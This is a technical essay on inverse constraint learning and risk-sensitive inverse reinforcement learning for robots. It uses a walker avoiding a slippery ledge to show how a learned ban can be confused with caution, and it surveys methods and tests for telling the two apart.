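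Recalculating the multiplier answers the objection about size only if a constraint is appropriate. IRL learns a cost for the ledge whether the ledge is banned or the walker merely dislikes it. A designer who turns that cost into a constraint assumes that the walker was following a rule, but the recordings support this no more than they support leaving the cost as a penalty.

Recording several tasks can help separate the reward from whatever stays the same between tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A baseline method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives each demonstrator a separate reward and all of them one shared penalty. A shared penalty is more likely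 to represent a rule than a penalty that appears in only one task. But people who hate broken plates will also be careful with them in every task, so a shared penalty may still represent a dislike the demonstrators have in common.

### Households that never borrow

Economists face the same difficulty when they study saving. Suppose a household has a 1% chance each year of losing its whole income, has no insurance, and must repay its debts. If having nothing to live on would be bad enough, the household will build up savings and never borrow, even when a bank offers it a loan. Economists call this precautionary saving. Another household would borrow, but no bank will lend to it. Neither household's account ever goes below zero, so economists can't tell the two apart by their balances until something changes. With unemployment insurance, the cautious household might start borrowing, but the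 other still couldn't get a loan. Cao and colleagues draw a similar connection to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that patterns estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their decisions.

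## How the wrong explanation fails in new conditions

On the original slope, a robot that has wrongly inferred a ban behaves just like one that has wrongly inferred caution. Both take the detour and incur its penalty of 6, as the walker does, so neither mistake shows in their records. Their behavior can differ only if conditions change. For example, someone could fit the ledge with a handrail that makes slipping impossible, or a flood could lengthen the detour until its penalty is 45, leaving the ledge unchanged.

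If the walker was only cautious, ranking paths by the average cost of their worst tenth of outcomes (CVaR), they would take the ledge after either change. With the handrail, the ledge always has a cost of 2. After the flood, it has a CVaR of 22, and even a fall has a lower cost (42) than the detour. A robot that mistook this caution for a ban would keep taking the detour, with a cost of 6 instead of 2 after the handrail goes up and 45 instead of an expected 4 after the flood.

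If the walker was obeying a ban, they would keep taking the detour however bad it became. A robot that has mistaken the ban for caution compares 2 for the ledge with 6 for the detour, or 22 with 45, and walks onto the forbidden ledge both times.

If the robot infers a ban that doesn't exist, its own cost function measures the waste. The planner can show that the ledge would have cost 2, and an engineer who sees that every crossing costs 4 can ask whether the ban is real. If the robot misses a real ban, nothing in its cost function represents the rule, so the violation registers only as a lower cost for crossing the slope. Someone else, such as the neighbour who owns the ledge, has to notice it.

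Small changes may reveal neither mistake. If the chance of a slip falls from 5% to 2%, the ledge's CVaR is still 10, so the cautious walker and both robots keep taking the detour. The same happens if the detour's penalty rises to 20.

An engineer who can't tell which explanation is right can still compare what the mistakes would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the ban is real, $K$ the harm of breaking it, and $w$ the waste of obeying a ban that doesn't exist. Staying off the ledge is better on average when

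$$pK>(1-p)\,w,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{w}{K+w}.$$

If breaking the ban does 100 units of harm, a robot on the slope with the handrail should stay off the ledge whenever the ban is more than about 4% likely. After the flood, $w$ is 41 and the threshold rises to 29%. Waste can also be the greater harm. If the flood closes the detour, a robot that wrongly believes the ledge is banned can't cross at all, which is serious if it is carrying medicine.

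Researchers who test learned constraints in new environments need to measure both missed prohibitions and false ones. *ILCL* (2025) transfers learned constraints to randomly generated environments and counts a run as a violation if it breaks the true constraint at any step. A violation rate alone can't detect a false prohibition, because a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their constraint network only on artificial examples of forbidden behaviour. The network rejected every step in a comparison dataset, and two of the five simulated robots committed no violations but earned total rewards of −3 and −6. With the full method, the same two robots earned 2,338 and 410, but 54 and 74 of every thousand steps were violations.

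Some methods are safer but less efficient. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* permits only policies whose average features are a weighted mixture of those in the safe demonstrations. If the unknown safety costs are linear in the features and every demonstration stays within the budget, so does every mixture. The paper proves that this guarantees safety and that ordinary IRL can't. On the slope, every demonstration is a detour, so the robot would take the detour even when there is a handrail.

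### A penalty that was only just large enough

A learner can also recognise that the ledge itself is the problem but record the ban as a penalty added to the ledge's score, where lower scores are better. A penalty of just over 2 is enough to explain the detours on the original slope. With that penalty, the ledge scores about 4 against the detour's 6 when there is a handrail, and about 6 against 45 after the flood, so the robot breaks the ban both times. Preventing this would take a penalty of more than 4 with the handrail and more than 41 after the flood.

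Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint still excludes any action that is truly forbidden in both environments, however much reward the action would bring in the new one. They also derive conditions under which a penalty fails. In essence, the new rewards or transition probabilities must raise the value of a forbidden action by more than the margin that had kept it below the alternatives. Constraints with a positive budget give weaker protection than hard constraints, because they let a robot visit any state if it does so rarely or late enough. Even then, a learned cost is more robust than a penalty to changes in the reward.

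Yue and colleagues ran experiments in four grids where 5% of actions were random. They then raised that share to 10% and increased the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. Policies based on the old penalties entered forbidden cells. Policies based on learned constraints stopped doing so as training continued, and their reward approached the expert's. The constraints took more data to learn. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

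The demonstrators in these grids were avoiding cells that were actually forbidden. If a demonstrator is only cautious, the learned constraint applies just as strictly when the rewards change, so the robot keeps avoiding a harmless ledge no matter how much reward it gives up. Yue and colleagues also bound the loss of reward after a transfer. This loss stays small if the learned cost is accurate and the two environments have similar transition probabilities, but the bound assumes that the true constraint is the same in both.

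### Learning where failure becomes unavoidable

Liu and colleagues write that learned constraints can generalize effectively across environments. One of their own examples gives a reason for doubt, since cars need to keep a larger distance in bad weather. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 10 metres per second, that is 10 metres if $b$ is 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if a wet road halves $b$. The driver wants to avoid the same collision on both roads, but on the wet road it becomes unavoidable 10 metres further from the obstacle.

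In control engineering, the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube contains $\mathcal{F}$ and all the states from which the car can no longer reliably avoid $\mathcal{F}$.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, ask which of the two sets constraint inference finds. They describe movement by $\dot{s}=f(s,a,d,t)$, where $a$ is the robot's control and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind. A state is safe if some control policy $\pi_a$ keeps the robot out of $\mathcal{F}$ forever, whatever the disturbance does:

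$$S^{\text{safe}}=\{s_0:\ \exists\,\pi_a\ \forall\,\pi_d\ \forall\,t\ge 0,\ \ \xi^{\pi_a,\pi_d}_{s_0}(t)\notin\mathcal{F}\}.$$

Here $\pi_d$ is a policy for the disturbance and $\xi$ is the resulting path. The backward reachable tube, $\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, is everything outside this safe set.

Their lemma compares two demonstrators with the same goal. One maximises performance while never entering $\mathcal{F}$, and the other does so while never entering $\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$. The lemma states that both have exactly the same best policies. The proof has two steps:

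1. A policy that entered the tube would end up in $\mathcal{F}$, so a demonstrator who avoids $\mathcal{F}$ also avoids the tube.
2. The tube contains $\mathcal{F}$, so a demonstrator who avoids the tube also avoids $\mathcal{F}$.

The two demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies and rank them the same way. No number of safe recordings can show whether a driver is avoiding only the wall or the larger set of states from which the worst disturbance makes a crash inevitable. This holds for drivers who guard against that disturbance. In light wind, a bolder driver could cut through the edge of that set without crashing.

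The theorem says which set a learner will choose, given this tie. The learner knows the reward and starts with no constraint. Because its policy includes a bonus for causal entropy, it visits every state at least occasionally. The demonstrator's policy has the same bonus but respects the true constraint, so it visits every state outside the tube and none inside. The learner then trains a classifier to give higher scores to states that its own policy visits than to states the demonstrator visits. The best possible classifier is

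$$\hat{c}(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demo}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite exactly where $\rho_{\text{demo}}$ is zero, which is the tube. One round of training is enough.

This result requires a perfect solver, a classifier that can represent any function, and a demonstrator whose policy is the unique optimum under the entropy bonus. The most demanding assumption is that the demonstrator covers the whole safe region. Qadri and colleagues note that this is hard to guarantee with one task, but that several tasks sharing a constraint can cover the region together. A cautious demonstrator may still avoid some survivable areas, and the classifier would add them to the tube because it gives an infinite score to any state the demonstrator never visits.

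### Agile and less agile vehicles

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car whose state was its position and heading. It had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1, while disturbances pushed it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. In the agile version, the controls could change this speed by up to 1.5 and turn the car at a rate of up to 1.5. In the less agile version, both limits were 0.7.

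When facing the obstacle, an agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is enough to resist even a diagonal push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a push of 0.6 still carries it towards the obstacle at 0.5.

For each version, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations, with different starting points and goals, from programs that knew where the obstacle was. They then learned a constraint using Kim, Swamy and colleagues' method for several tasks that share a constraint, and separately calculated the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states. The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and each car's learned constraint resembled its true tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

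For the agile car, the tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers thought they were recovering the failure set, since studies of constraint inference often use agile robots. Their experiment tests what the learner recovers, but they rely on theory for what happens when a different vehicle uses the constraint.

If the demonstrator is much more agile than the new robot, the learned constraint is nearly the obstacle itself. By the lemma, the new robot can do about as well with this constraint as with its own tube, provided it plans ahead using its own dynamics. Suppose the car that needs 20 metres to stop is given a constraint learned from the car that stops in 10. If it checks only whether its current state is permitted, it can drive to within 10 metres of the wall at full speed without breaking the constraint, and then crash.

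If the demonstrator is less agile than the new robot, the learned tube is too large. The robot avoids states it could handle easily, so it wastes time or reward, much as it would with a false ban. In a narrow gap between two obstacles, the learned tubes may overlap, so the robot has no permitted way through.

Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one, but their definitions imply none if the tubes are exact. The learned tube contains the obstacle and lies inside the less agile vehicle's own tube. Outside its own tube, that vehicle can by definition stay outside forever, so it can also avoid the learned tube. Inside its own tube, it can't reliably avoid the obstacle, so it can't reliably avoid the learned tube either. It therefore has to avoid the same states whether the constraint is the obstacle or the learned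 tube.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so intersecting exact tubes would lose none of it. Learned tubes might lose some, because if one constraint misses part of the obstacle, the intersection misses it too. The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the dynamics and costs to learn only a guaranteed subset of the constraint, and it generalizes across dynamics. A robot that treats this subset as complete may enter the rest of the forbidden region.

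### Worst-case dynamics and attitudes to risk

The result about tubes doesn't involve the demonstrator's attitude to risk. A tube depends on what the robot can do and on how large the disturbances can get, but not on how likely they are. If we treat a slip on the slope as a disturbance that may happen whenever someone is on the ledge, then in the worst case it does happen. The ledge therefore belongs to the ditch's tube, whether the chance of a slip is 5% or one in a million.

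A walker whose only rule is never to risk the ditch will therefore differ from a CVaR walker after the flood, when the CVaR walker takes the ledge and the strict walker doesn't. Both use the ledge once the handrail has made slipping impossible, because the tube then shrinks to the ditch itself. A robot that stored the ledge as forbidden would be wrong about both walkers when the handrail is in place, but only about the CVaR walker after the flood.

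The learner fails in both cases because it records only where the demonstrator didn't go, which depended on both the demonstrator's reason for staying away and the conditions at the time. A fall may be equally harmful everywhere, but the distance a sensible person keeps from it depends on the brakes, the wind, the odds of falling and how hard it is to go around. A planner that has only the recorded boundary can't recalculate that distance for new conditions.

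### Caution on top of caution

A planner with its own safety margin can make a learned boundary even more restrictive. Suppose a footpath near the ledge is so badly marked that one walker in twenty strays onto the ledge, where the chance of falling into the ditch is also 5%. The chance of falling from this path is then $0.05\times0.05$, or 0.25%, so a robot with a 1% limit on falls should use it. But if the robot has learned that the ledge is forbidden, and applies its 1% limit to entering forbidden places, it refuses the path because the chance of straying onto the ledge is 5%. The learned boundary already includes a margin for slips, and the robot's limit adds a second one.

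The margins can keep growing if robots learn from one another. A second robot that watches the first will also conclude that the footpath is forbidden. It may then refuse a third path with a 5% chance of leading onto the footpath, even though the chance of ending in the ditch from there is one in 8,000.

Exact tubes don't grow in this way while the dynamics stay the same. A robot outside its tube can always stay outside, so calculating the tube of a tube returns the original. The problem arises when planners treat an avoided region as the harm itself and then add a buffer or a probability tolerance.

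One way to prevent this is to treat everything outside the learned set as a region where the robot can remain safe. Yang and Sibai (2025), following Qadri and colleagues, do this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, and train a safety filter on the resulting labels. The filter is a program that changes a robot's planned controls as little as possible to keep it safe. In four simulated tasks, it performed about as well as a filter trained on the true labels. They warn that if an expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the learned set will be too large, and the filter will keep the robot out of states where it could have remained safe. Their experts were programs built around that same controller, so the tests don't show how oversized the set would be if the expert were a cautious person.

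Another approach is to model the demonstrator's margin and work back to the rule behind it. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that observe each other. Each robot runs a safety filter, and the others use the filter's structure to infer that robot's constraints from its actions. The paper proves that the inference converges under certain conditions and tests the method on four-legged robots. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) assumes a demonstrator who satisfies the constraints even under the worst noise in movement and measurement, then searches for constraints that would make this cautious behaviour locally optimal. Both methods depend on knowing what form the caution takes. If a demonstrator kept an extra metre away out of nervousness, the inferred obstacle would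 be about a metre wider.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator or the odds

IRL has the same weakness when the learner misjudges how the demonstrator makes decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's assumptions before the learner infers the wrong reward. They study behavioural models, functions that turn a reward into a policy.

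Suppose the learner assumes the model $f(R)$, but the demonstrator behaves according to $f(t(R))$, where $t$ is some transformation of the reward. The learner then infers $t(R)$ instead of $R$. This is harmless if $t$ preserves what matters, such as which policy is best or how all policies rank. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong temperature may infer a reward twice as large as the true one, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Misinterpreting CVaR caution is harmful because a risk-neutral learner has to attribute the caution to a larger penalty for the ledge or for falling, which changes how paths rank in new conditions.

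*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how well three common models of a demonstrator tolerate errors. The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates none. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the demonstrator favours actions that would turn out better if it acted optimally afterwards, tolerates many kinds. The causal entropy model is in between. None of the three is robust to wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor.

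On the slope, a learner that overestimates the chance of a slip can underestimate the cost of a fall. If a risk-neutral walker who makes mistakes uses the ledge on 88% of crossings, those choices imply that the ledge's average cost is 4 and the detour's is 6. The true chance of a slip is 5%, but the learner believes it is 10%, so it concludes that a fall adds only 20 units, because $2+0.1\times20=4$. On a new slope, where the true and believed chances of a slip are both 15%, a robot using this estimate puts the ledge's cost at 5 and takes it, although the true average is 8.

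In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one, not only whether the two are equivalent. They derive exact conditions for keeping this error below a chosen threshold, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate's analysis leaves out environments with constraints, so it doesn't directly cover an unknown ban. The closest case is a wrong belief about which options the demonstrator had, since a learner that doesn't know about the ban would wrongly treat the ledge as an option the walker had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that such mistakes can be catastrophic for reward inference. They also describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning the reward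 and the behavioural model together from a single stream of behaviour. If the learner prefers the simplest combination, there will always be degenerate solutions that explain the behaviour but get the person's goals wrong. Inferring a walker's rules and attitude to risk together from a year of detours risks the same problem.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* gives a more encouraging result on a narrower question. It proves a bound on how much worse a causal entropy learner performs when its environment has different transition probabilities from the expert's, based on the distance between the two sets of probabilities. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's warning about the reward itself, because a learner can perform well in one environment with a reward that would mislead it in another.

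Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for constraints whose general form is known, such as a line at an unknown position that a robot must not cross. If the learner's model of movement is slightly wrong, the inferred position shifts roughly in proportion to the error. The proof requires the same parts of the constraint to remain active, so it covers only small errors and doesn't apply to a model that leaves out slips altogether.

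Their experiments also show that the inferred limit can be wrong in either direction. In one task, a four-legged robot was not allowed to move back beyond −3. From one demonstration, their method placed the limit at −2.05, which ruled out almost a unit of permitted space. ICSDICE, the method they compare it with, placed it at −3.99, which would let the robot go nearly a unit too far.

### Training against an opponent

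*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that ignoring differences between the training environment and the real one can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. To prepare for these differences, its method trains the learner against an opponent policy that represents the effect of wrong dynamics. The learner looks for a policy that stays safe despite the opponent, then adjusts the constraint until its policies match the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues note that the approach covers a predefined and limited range of dynamics.

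Robots need this kind of protection even when they know the rule. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy can satisfy a constraint throughout training and easily violate it after deployment, because the real environment behaves differently. On the slope, a policy with a 1% limit on falls might use a path where the chance of falling is 0.5% in dry weather but 3% in the rain.

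Training against an opponent can also change which explanation the learner reaches. Since CVaR amounts to planning against an adversary, a learner trained with an opponent behaves much like a cautious one. If the opponent acts to raise the walker's total cost and can push the chance of a slip above 10%, the learner rates the ledge as worse than the detour. It then takes the detour without any constraint, which is correct if the walker was cautious. If the ledge is actually forbidden, the learner never infers the ban, because its behaviour already matches the walker's. Once the handrail goes up, the opponent can no longer cause slips, and the robot walks onto the forbidden ledge.

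## Choosing tests that separate the explanations

An engineer doesn't have to wait until a robot walks onto a forbidden ledge to find out that it has the wrong explanation. The demonstrator can face the changed conditions first. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the explanations that fit the recordings so far, and work out what each one predicts.
2. Find a setting in which they predict different choices.
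3. Record the demonstrator's choices there.
4. Compare how probable each explanation made those choices.
5. Use the best explanation to predict choices in a further setting that played no part in the comparison, and check the prediction.

The demonstrator has to make these choices, because a robot that tries the ledge itself learns only how often the footing gives way.

### Four changes to the slope

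Five explanations for the walker's detours remain. The walker may be obeying a ban on the ledge, keeping the chance of a fall to at most 1%, minimizing CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, minimizing average cost plus 0.1 times the variance, or acting risk-neutrally with a fall adding 100 to the cost. A budget of 0.01 falls per crossing makes the same predictions here as the 1% limit. Four changes to the slope can separate the five explanations.

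The first is the handrail, which makes everyone without a ban prefer the ledge.

The second test is the flood, which raises the detour's cost to 45. The ban and the 1% limit still rule out the ledge, but a walker who fits any of the other three explanations now takes it.

In the third, a slip is lucky because the walker lands beside something worth 40 instead of in the ditch. The average cost of the ledge is $0.95\times 2+0.05\times(-38)=0$, and the worst tenth of crossings all cost 2. But the variance is $0.05\times 0.95\times 40^2=76$, so the variance-averse walker scores the ledge at 7.6 and stays on the detour.

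In the fourth test, the ledge is drier and the chance of a slip falls to 3%. The CVaR is $(0.03\times 42+0.07\times 2)/0.1=14$, and the score with the variance penalty is $3.2+0.1\times 46.6=7.9$. Both are above 6, and 3% is above the 1% limit, so the walkers who use these criteria don't change paths. Only the walker who dreads a fall does, because $2+0.03\times 100=5$, which is below 6.

The table gives each prediction, with the ledge's score followed by the detour's.

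| Explanation | Handrail | Flood | Lucky slip | Drier ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the ledge | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| At most a 1% chance of a fall | ledge (2, 6) | detour | ledge (0, 6) | detour |
| CVaR, worst 10% | ledge (2, 6) | ledge (22, 45) | ledge (2, 6) | detour (14, 6) |
| Mean plus 0.1 times variance | ledge (2, 6) | ledge (11.6, 45) | detour (7.6, 6) | detour (7.9, 6) |
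| Risk-neutral, fall costs 100 | ledge (2, 6) | ledge (7, 45) | ledge (0, 6) | ledge (5, 6) |

No two rows are the same, so the four choices together identify the explanation. Two tests with two possible results each can separate at most four explanations, so five need at least three tests. The flood, the lucky slip and the drier ledge would be enough.

The handrail test is still useful because whether the other three tests separate the explanations depends on the exact numbers. A variance-averse walker with a weight of 1 instead of 0.1 takes the detour in the flood (80 against 45), with the lucky slip (76 against 6) and on the drier ledge (about 50 against 6). Of the four changes, only the handrail distinguishes this walker from someone obeying a ban. It is also the only one that removes all danger to the person being tested.

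The drier-ledge test also depends on the numbers. At a 2% chance of a slip, the score with the variance penalty drops to 5.94, and the test no longer separates the walker with that penalty from the one who dreads a fall.

A walker can match the listed CVaR walker on all four tests and still have a different level of caution. Someone who averages over the worst fifth of outcomes makes the same four choices as someone who averages over the worst tenth. The fifth step is there to tell them apart. If the detour scores 15, where lower is better, and the ledge is as slippery as before, the walker who averages over the worst tenth scores the ledge at 22 and takes the detour. The walker who averages over the worst fifth scores the ledge at 12 and takes the ledge.

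### Paying 45 to avoid a cost of 42

If the walker in the flood test knows that the ledge can never cost more than 42 and still accepts a certain cost of 45, the choice rules out every coherent risk measure, not just CVaR at one level.

Every such measure is a worst-case average, and the ledge costs either 2 or 42, so its average is at most 42 whatever the probabilities:

$$\rho(\text{ledge})=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\left[(1-q)\times 2+q\times 42\right]\le 42<45=\rho(\text{detour}).$$

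Expected utility fails for a similar reason. The ledge's worst outcome is better than the detour's only outcome, so anyone who prefers lower costs should take the ledge, however strongly they dislike risk.

The argument doesn't rule out variance aversion, which isn't coherent and remains possible after the flood if its weight is above about 0.54. The argument also assumes that a fall is no worse than 42 for this walker. A walker who both dreads the ditch and is cautious, adding 100 for a fall and averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes, scores the ledge at 52 and accepts the 45 instead.

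That combination of dread and caution makes the same choice as the 1% limit in all four tests, but a ledge with a 0.9% chance of a slip separates them. The limit permits this ledge, so a walker who is otherwise risk-neutral takes it at an average cost of 2.36. The walker with both dread and caution scores it at 11 and stays on the detour.

### How strong the evidence is

Under the usual model of noisy choices, a walker with a handrail and no ban takes the detour by mistake with a probability of only 0.018, whereas a walker under a ban always takes it. One detour despite the handrail therefore favours the ban over CVaR by about 56 to 1, and two favour it by about 3,100 to 1. On the original slope, each detour favoured the ban by a factor of only 1.0000001.

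A detour also favors the ban by 56 to 1 over each of the other three explanations. Once nothing about the ledge is uncertain, attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice, as Lazzati and Metelli prove for utility functions. A dread of falling or a limit on falls doesn't affect it either, because no fall can happen. If all five explanations start out equally probable, the probability of the ban rises to 93% after one detour and 99.9% after two.

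A walker who obeys the ban never crosses the ledge, so one crossing would refute the ban if people never broke rules. If the learner instead assumes that a walker under the ban crosses one time in a thousand, a crossing favours caution over the ban by about 980 to 1. The crossing doesn't help the learner choose among the other four explanations, because it is equally probable under all of them.

The tests differ a lot in strength. A detour during the flood favours the ban over CVaR by about 10 billion to 1, because a CVaR walker would give up 23 units by taking it. But an obedient walker loses 45 units each time, and the test can't distinguish a ban from a 1% limit. A detour past the drier ledge favours the ban over the walker who dreads a fall by only 3.7 to 1, because that walker's two options differ by one unit.

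All of these ratios depend on the assumed noise in the walker's choices. If the walker is much less consistent, with a temperature of 4, the handrail test also gives only 3.7 to 1. A learner can estimate the temperature separately, from choices that involve neither risk nor rules, such as between two safe footpaths of different lengths.

### Letting a program choose the next question

For a real robot, the list of explanations may be too long to put in a table by hand. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method in which a program uses what it has learned so far to choose the environments where the expert gives demonstrations. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a teacher with a limited number of queries has to jointly choose a set of environments that would together resolve the remaining ambiguity and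 the feedback to give in each one.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) applies the idea to attitudes to risk. The learner has a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. It sets the probabilities of the outcomes, asks the person to choose, and uses the answer to design the next question.

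Any two different candidates provably have no best answer in common on at least one question. The proof requires at least three different costs. If the only possible costs were 2 and 42, everyone would choose the path with the smaller chance of 42, and we could learn nothing about attitudes to risk from the answers. The detour adds a third cost, 6, which makes the slope informative.

The learner keeps a weight for each candidate. A choice's regret is the extra risk the person would be taking on, by that candidate's own measure, compared with the best option. After $N$ answers, the weight of candidate $\ell$ is proportional to

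$$\exp\left(-k\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{regret}_\ell(a_n)\right),$$

where $a_n$ is the person's $n$th answer and $k$ sets how quickly the learner makes up its mind. A large $k$ saves questions, but the learner may settle on the wrong candidate.

To choose the next question, the learner can take the two candidates with the highest weights and look for the setting that separates them best. For each setting, it calculates the regret of each candidate's best option under the other candidate, then multiplies the two regrets. The product is large only if each candidate's best option is a clear mistake under the other.

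The same calculation works for candidates outside their family of risk measures. With the lucky slip, the CVaR walker would regret the detour by 4, and the variance-averse walker would regret the ledge by 1.6, for a product of 6.4. Raising the gain from 40 to 60 increases the second regret to 10.1 and the product to about 40, so the larger gain makes a much better test.

In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 possible environments, randomly chosen questions eventually identified the right candidate but took up to 5,000 rounds, while designed questions took far fewer. The intended application is automated financial advisers, which can ask a client only a few questions. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, when the costs are known, a single question can identify the right candidate if it has as many options as there are candidates, though they warn that people may choose badly from a long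 list.

The simulated people had no rules to obey. When their true attitude to risk wasn't on the list of candidates, the learner identified the closest candidate as the correct one. It would presumably make the same mistake if people were obeying a ban that wasn't on the list, so the engineer has to include the ban.

The engineer can also take the ban out of the question by offering the walker a gamble with the same numbers as the slope but no ledge. The walker chooses between losing 6 for certain and losing 2 with a 5% chance of losing 42 instead. A CVaR walker takes the certain loss, while a risk-neutral walker who stays off the ledge only because of a ban usually gambles. This comparison works only if people treat risks to money as they treat risks on a path, which the engineer would have to check.

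#### Choosing events and destinations

In the method of Majumdar and colleagues, each choice can cut away part of the risk envelope, but many choices only repeat an earlier cut. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) aims to avoid this repetition. The direction of each cut depends only on how the chosen action's costs vary between outcomes, so the learner can predict the direction before solving for the cut. The learner then favours random events that will probably lead to cuts in new directions.

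In a car-following task, the learner can choose the tests because it drives the car in front. It decides whether to brake, accelerate or keep going, and the person behind reacts. In simulations with six randomly generated systems and experts, each repeated 30 times, the active method converged faster and more consistently than the original method.

The evidence from people is more limited. Participants drove behind a simulated car that chose its manoeuvres from fixed probabilities. Chen and colleagues checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the events that turned out to be informative, and in the example they describe, it would have. They avoided repeated sessions because participants tended to change their driving style from one session to the next to "do better".

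Deliberately choosing events can also distort what the learner measures. Their model assumes that a person's view of the odds stays fixed, but they acknowledge that people adapt to what they see. A driver who notices the car in front braking more often has good reason to keep a larger distance, which the learner could mistake for greater risk aversion.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a program that chooses tests to locate a forbidden region. The program maintains a range of plausible boundaries for the region and finds the point where the boundary is least certain. It then picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route probably runs along the boundary there. The demonstrator travels from one to the other and never has to break the constraint. With a simulated drone, the program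 classified 99.2% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.2% when it chose starts and goals at random.

This is an efficient way to find a boundary, but it assumes that movement is deterministic and that any bend in the route comes from a constraint. On the slope, it would map the edge of the avoided area very accurately but always classify the area as forbidden.

### Many tasks with one constraint

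An engineer can sometimes get the variation without designing it, when demonstrators do different tasks in the same place. Kim and colleagues use this to correct a problem with learning from a single task. A learner that explores widely visits many places the demonstrator had no reason to go, and a constraint that forbids all of them fits the data well. With several tasks, the demonstrators together visit more places, so fewer harmless places look forbidden.

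One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The learner saw demonstrations of ten tasks, with different starting points and goals, and had to infer the walls. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have made more than half the tasks impossible. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

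Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many different demonstrator policies as there are combinations of state and action, if the constraint limits every demonstrator and no policy is a mixture of the others. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, that means 400 policies. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the task's length, but only slowly with the number of candidate constraints.

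Both results assume that the tasks have different rewards but the same dynamics. On the slope, the tasks could differ by a flood, which changes the rewards, but not by a handrail, which changes the dynamics. Suppose the walker runs ten errands on which the detour costs between 5 and 20. A CVaR walker avoids the ledge every time because its CVaR cost is 22, so the learner infers a constraint shared by all ten errands. One errand with a detour costing 45 would be more informative than all ten, because the CVaR walker would then take the ledge. Changing the dynamics as well would help further. Qadri and colleagues apply the same idea when they propose intersecting constraints learned from different vehicles.

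### Several walkers on the same slope

A rule usually applies to everyone, while attitudes to risk vary from person to person. Ten different people taking the detour is therefore stronger evidence of a ban than one person taking it ten times.

How strongly this result favours a ban depends on how common caution is. Suppose that, without a ban, each of the ten would independently have a 75% chance of taking the detour. All ten would then do so about 6% of the time, so the result favours the ban by 18 to 1. If each had a 95% chance instead, the result would favour the ban by only 1.7 to 1. The comparison is therefore most useful where the danger is moderate and sensible people would disagree about it, and much less useful where everyone would be cautious anyway, such as on a ledge above a 100-metre drop.

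The walkers also have to decide independently. Ten people who follow the same worn footpath, or who had the same cautious instructor, provide little more evidence than one. A single crossing by an eleventh person doesn't rule out a ban if that person owns the ledge or hasn't seen the sign.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Its method takes unlabelled demonstrations from people with different preferences and alternates between sorting them into groups, estimating each group's reward, and looking for states that, if forbidden, would make the demonstrations more likely across all the groups. In the paper's example, one type of traveller prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, but neither may enter water.

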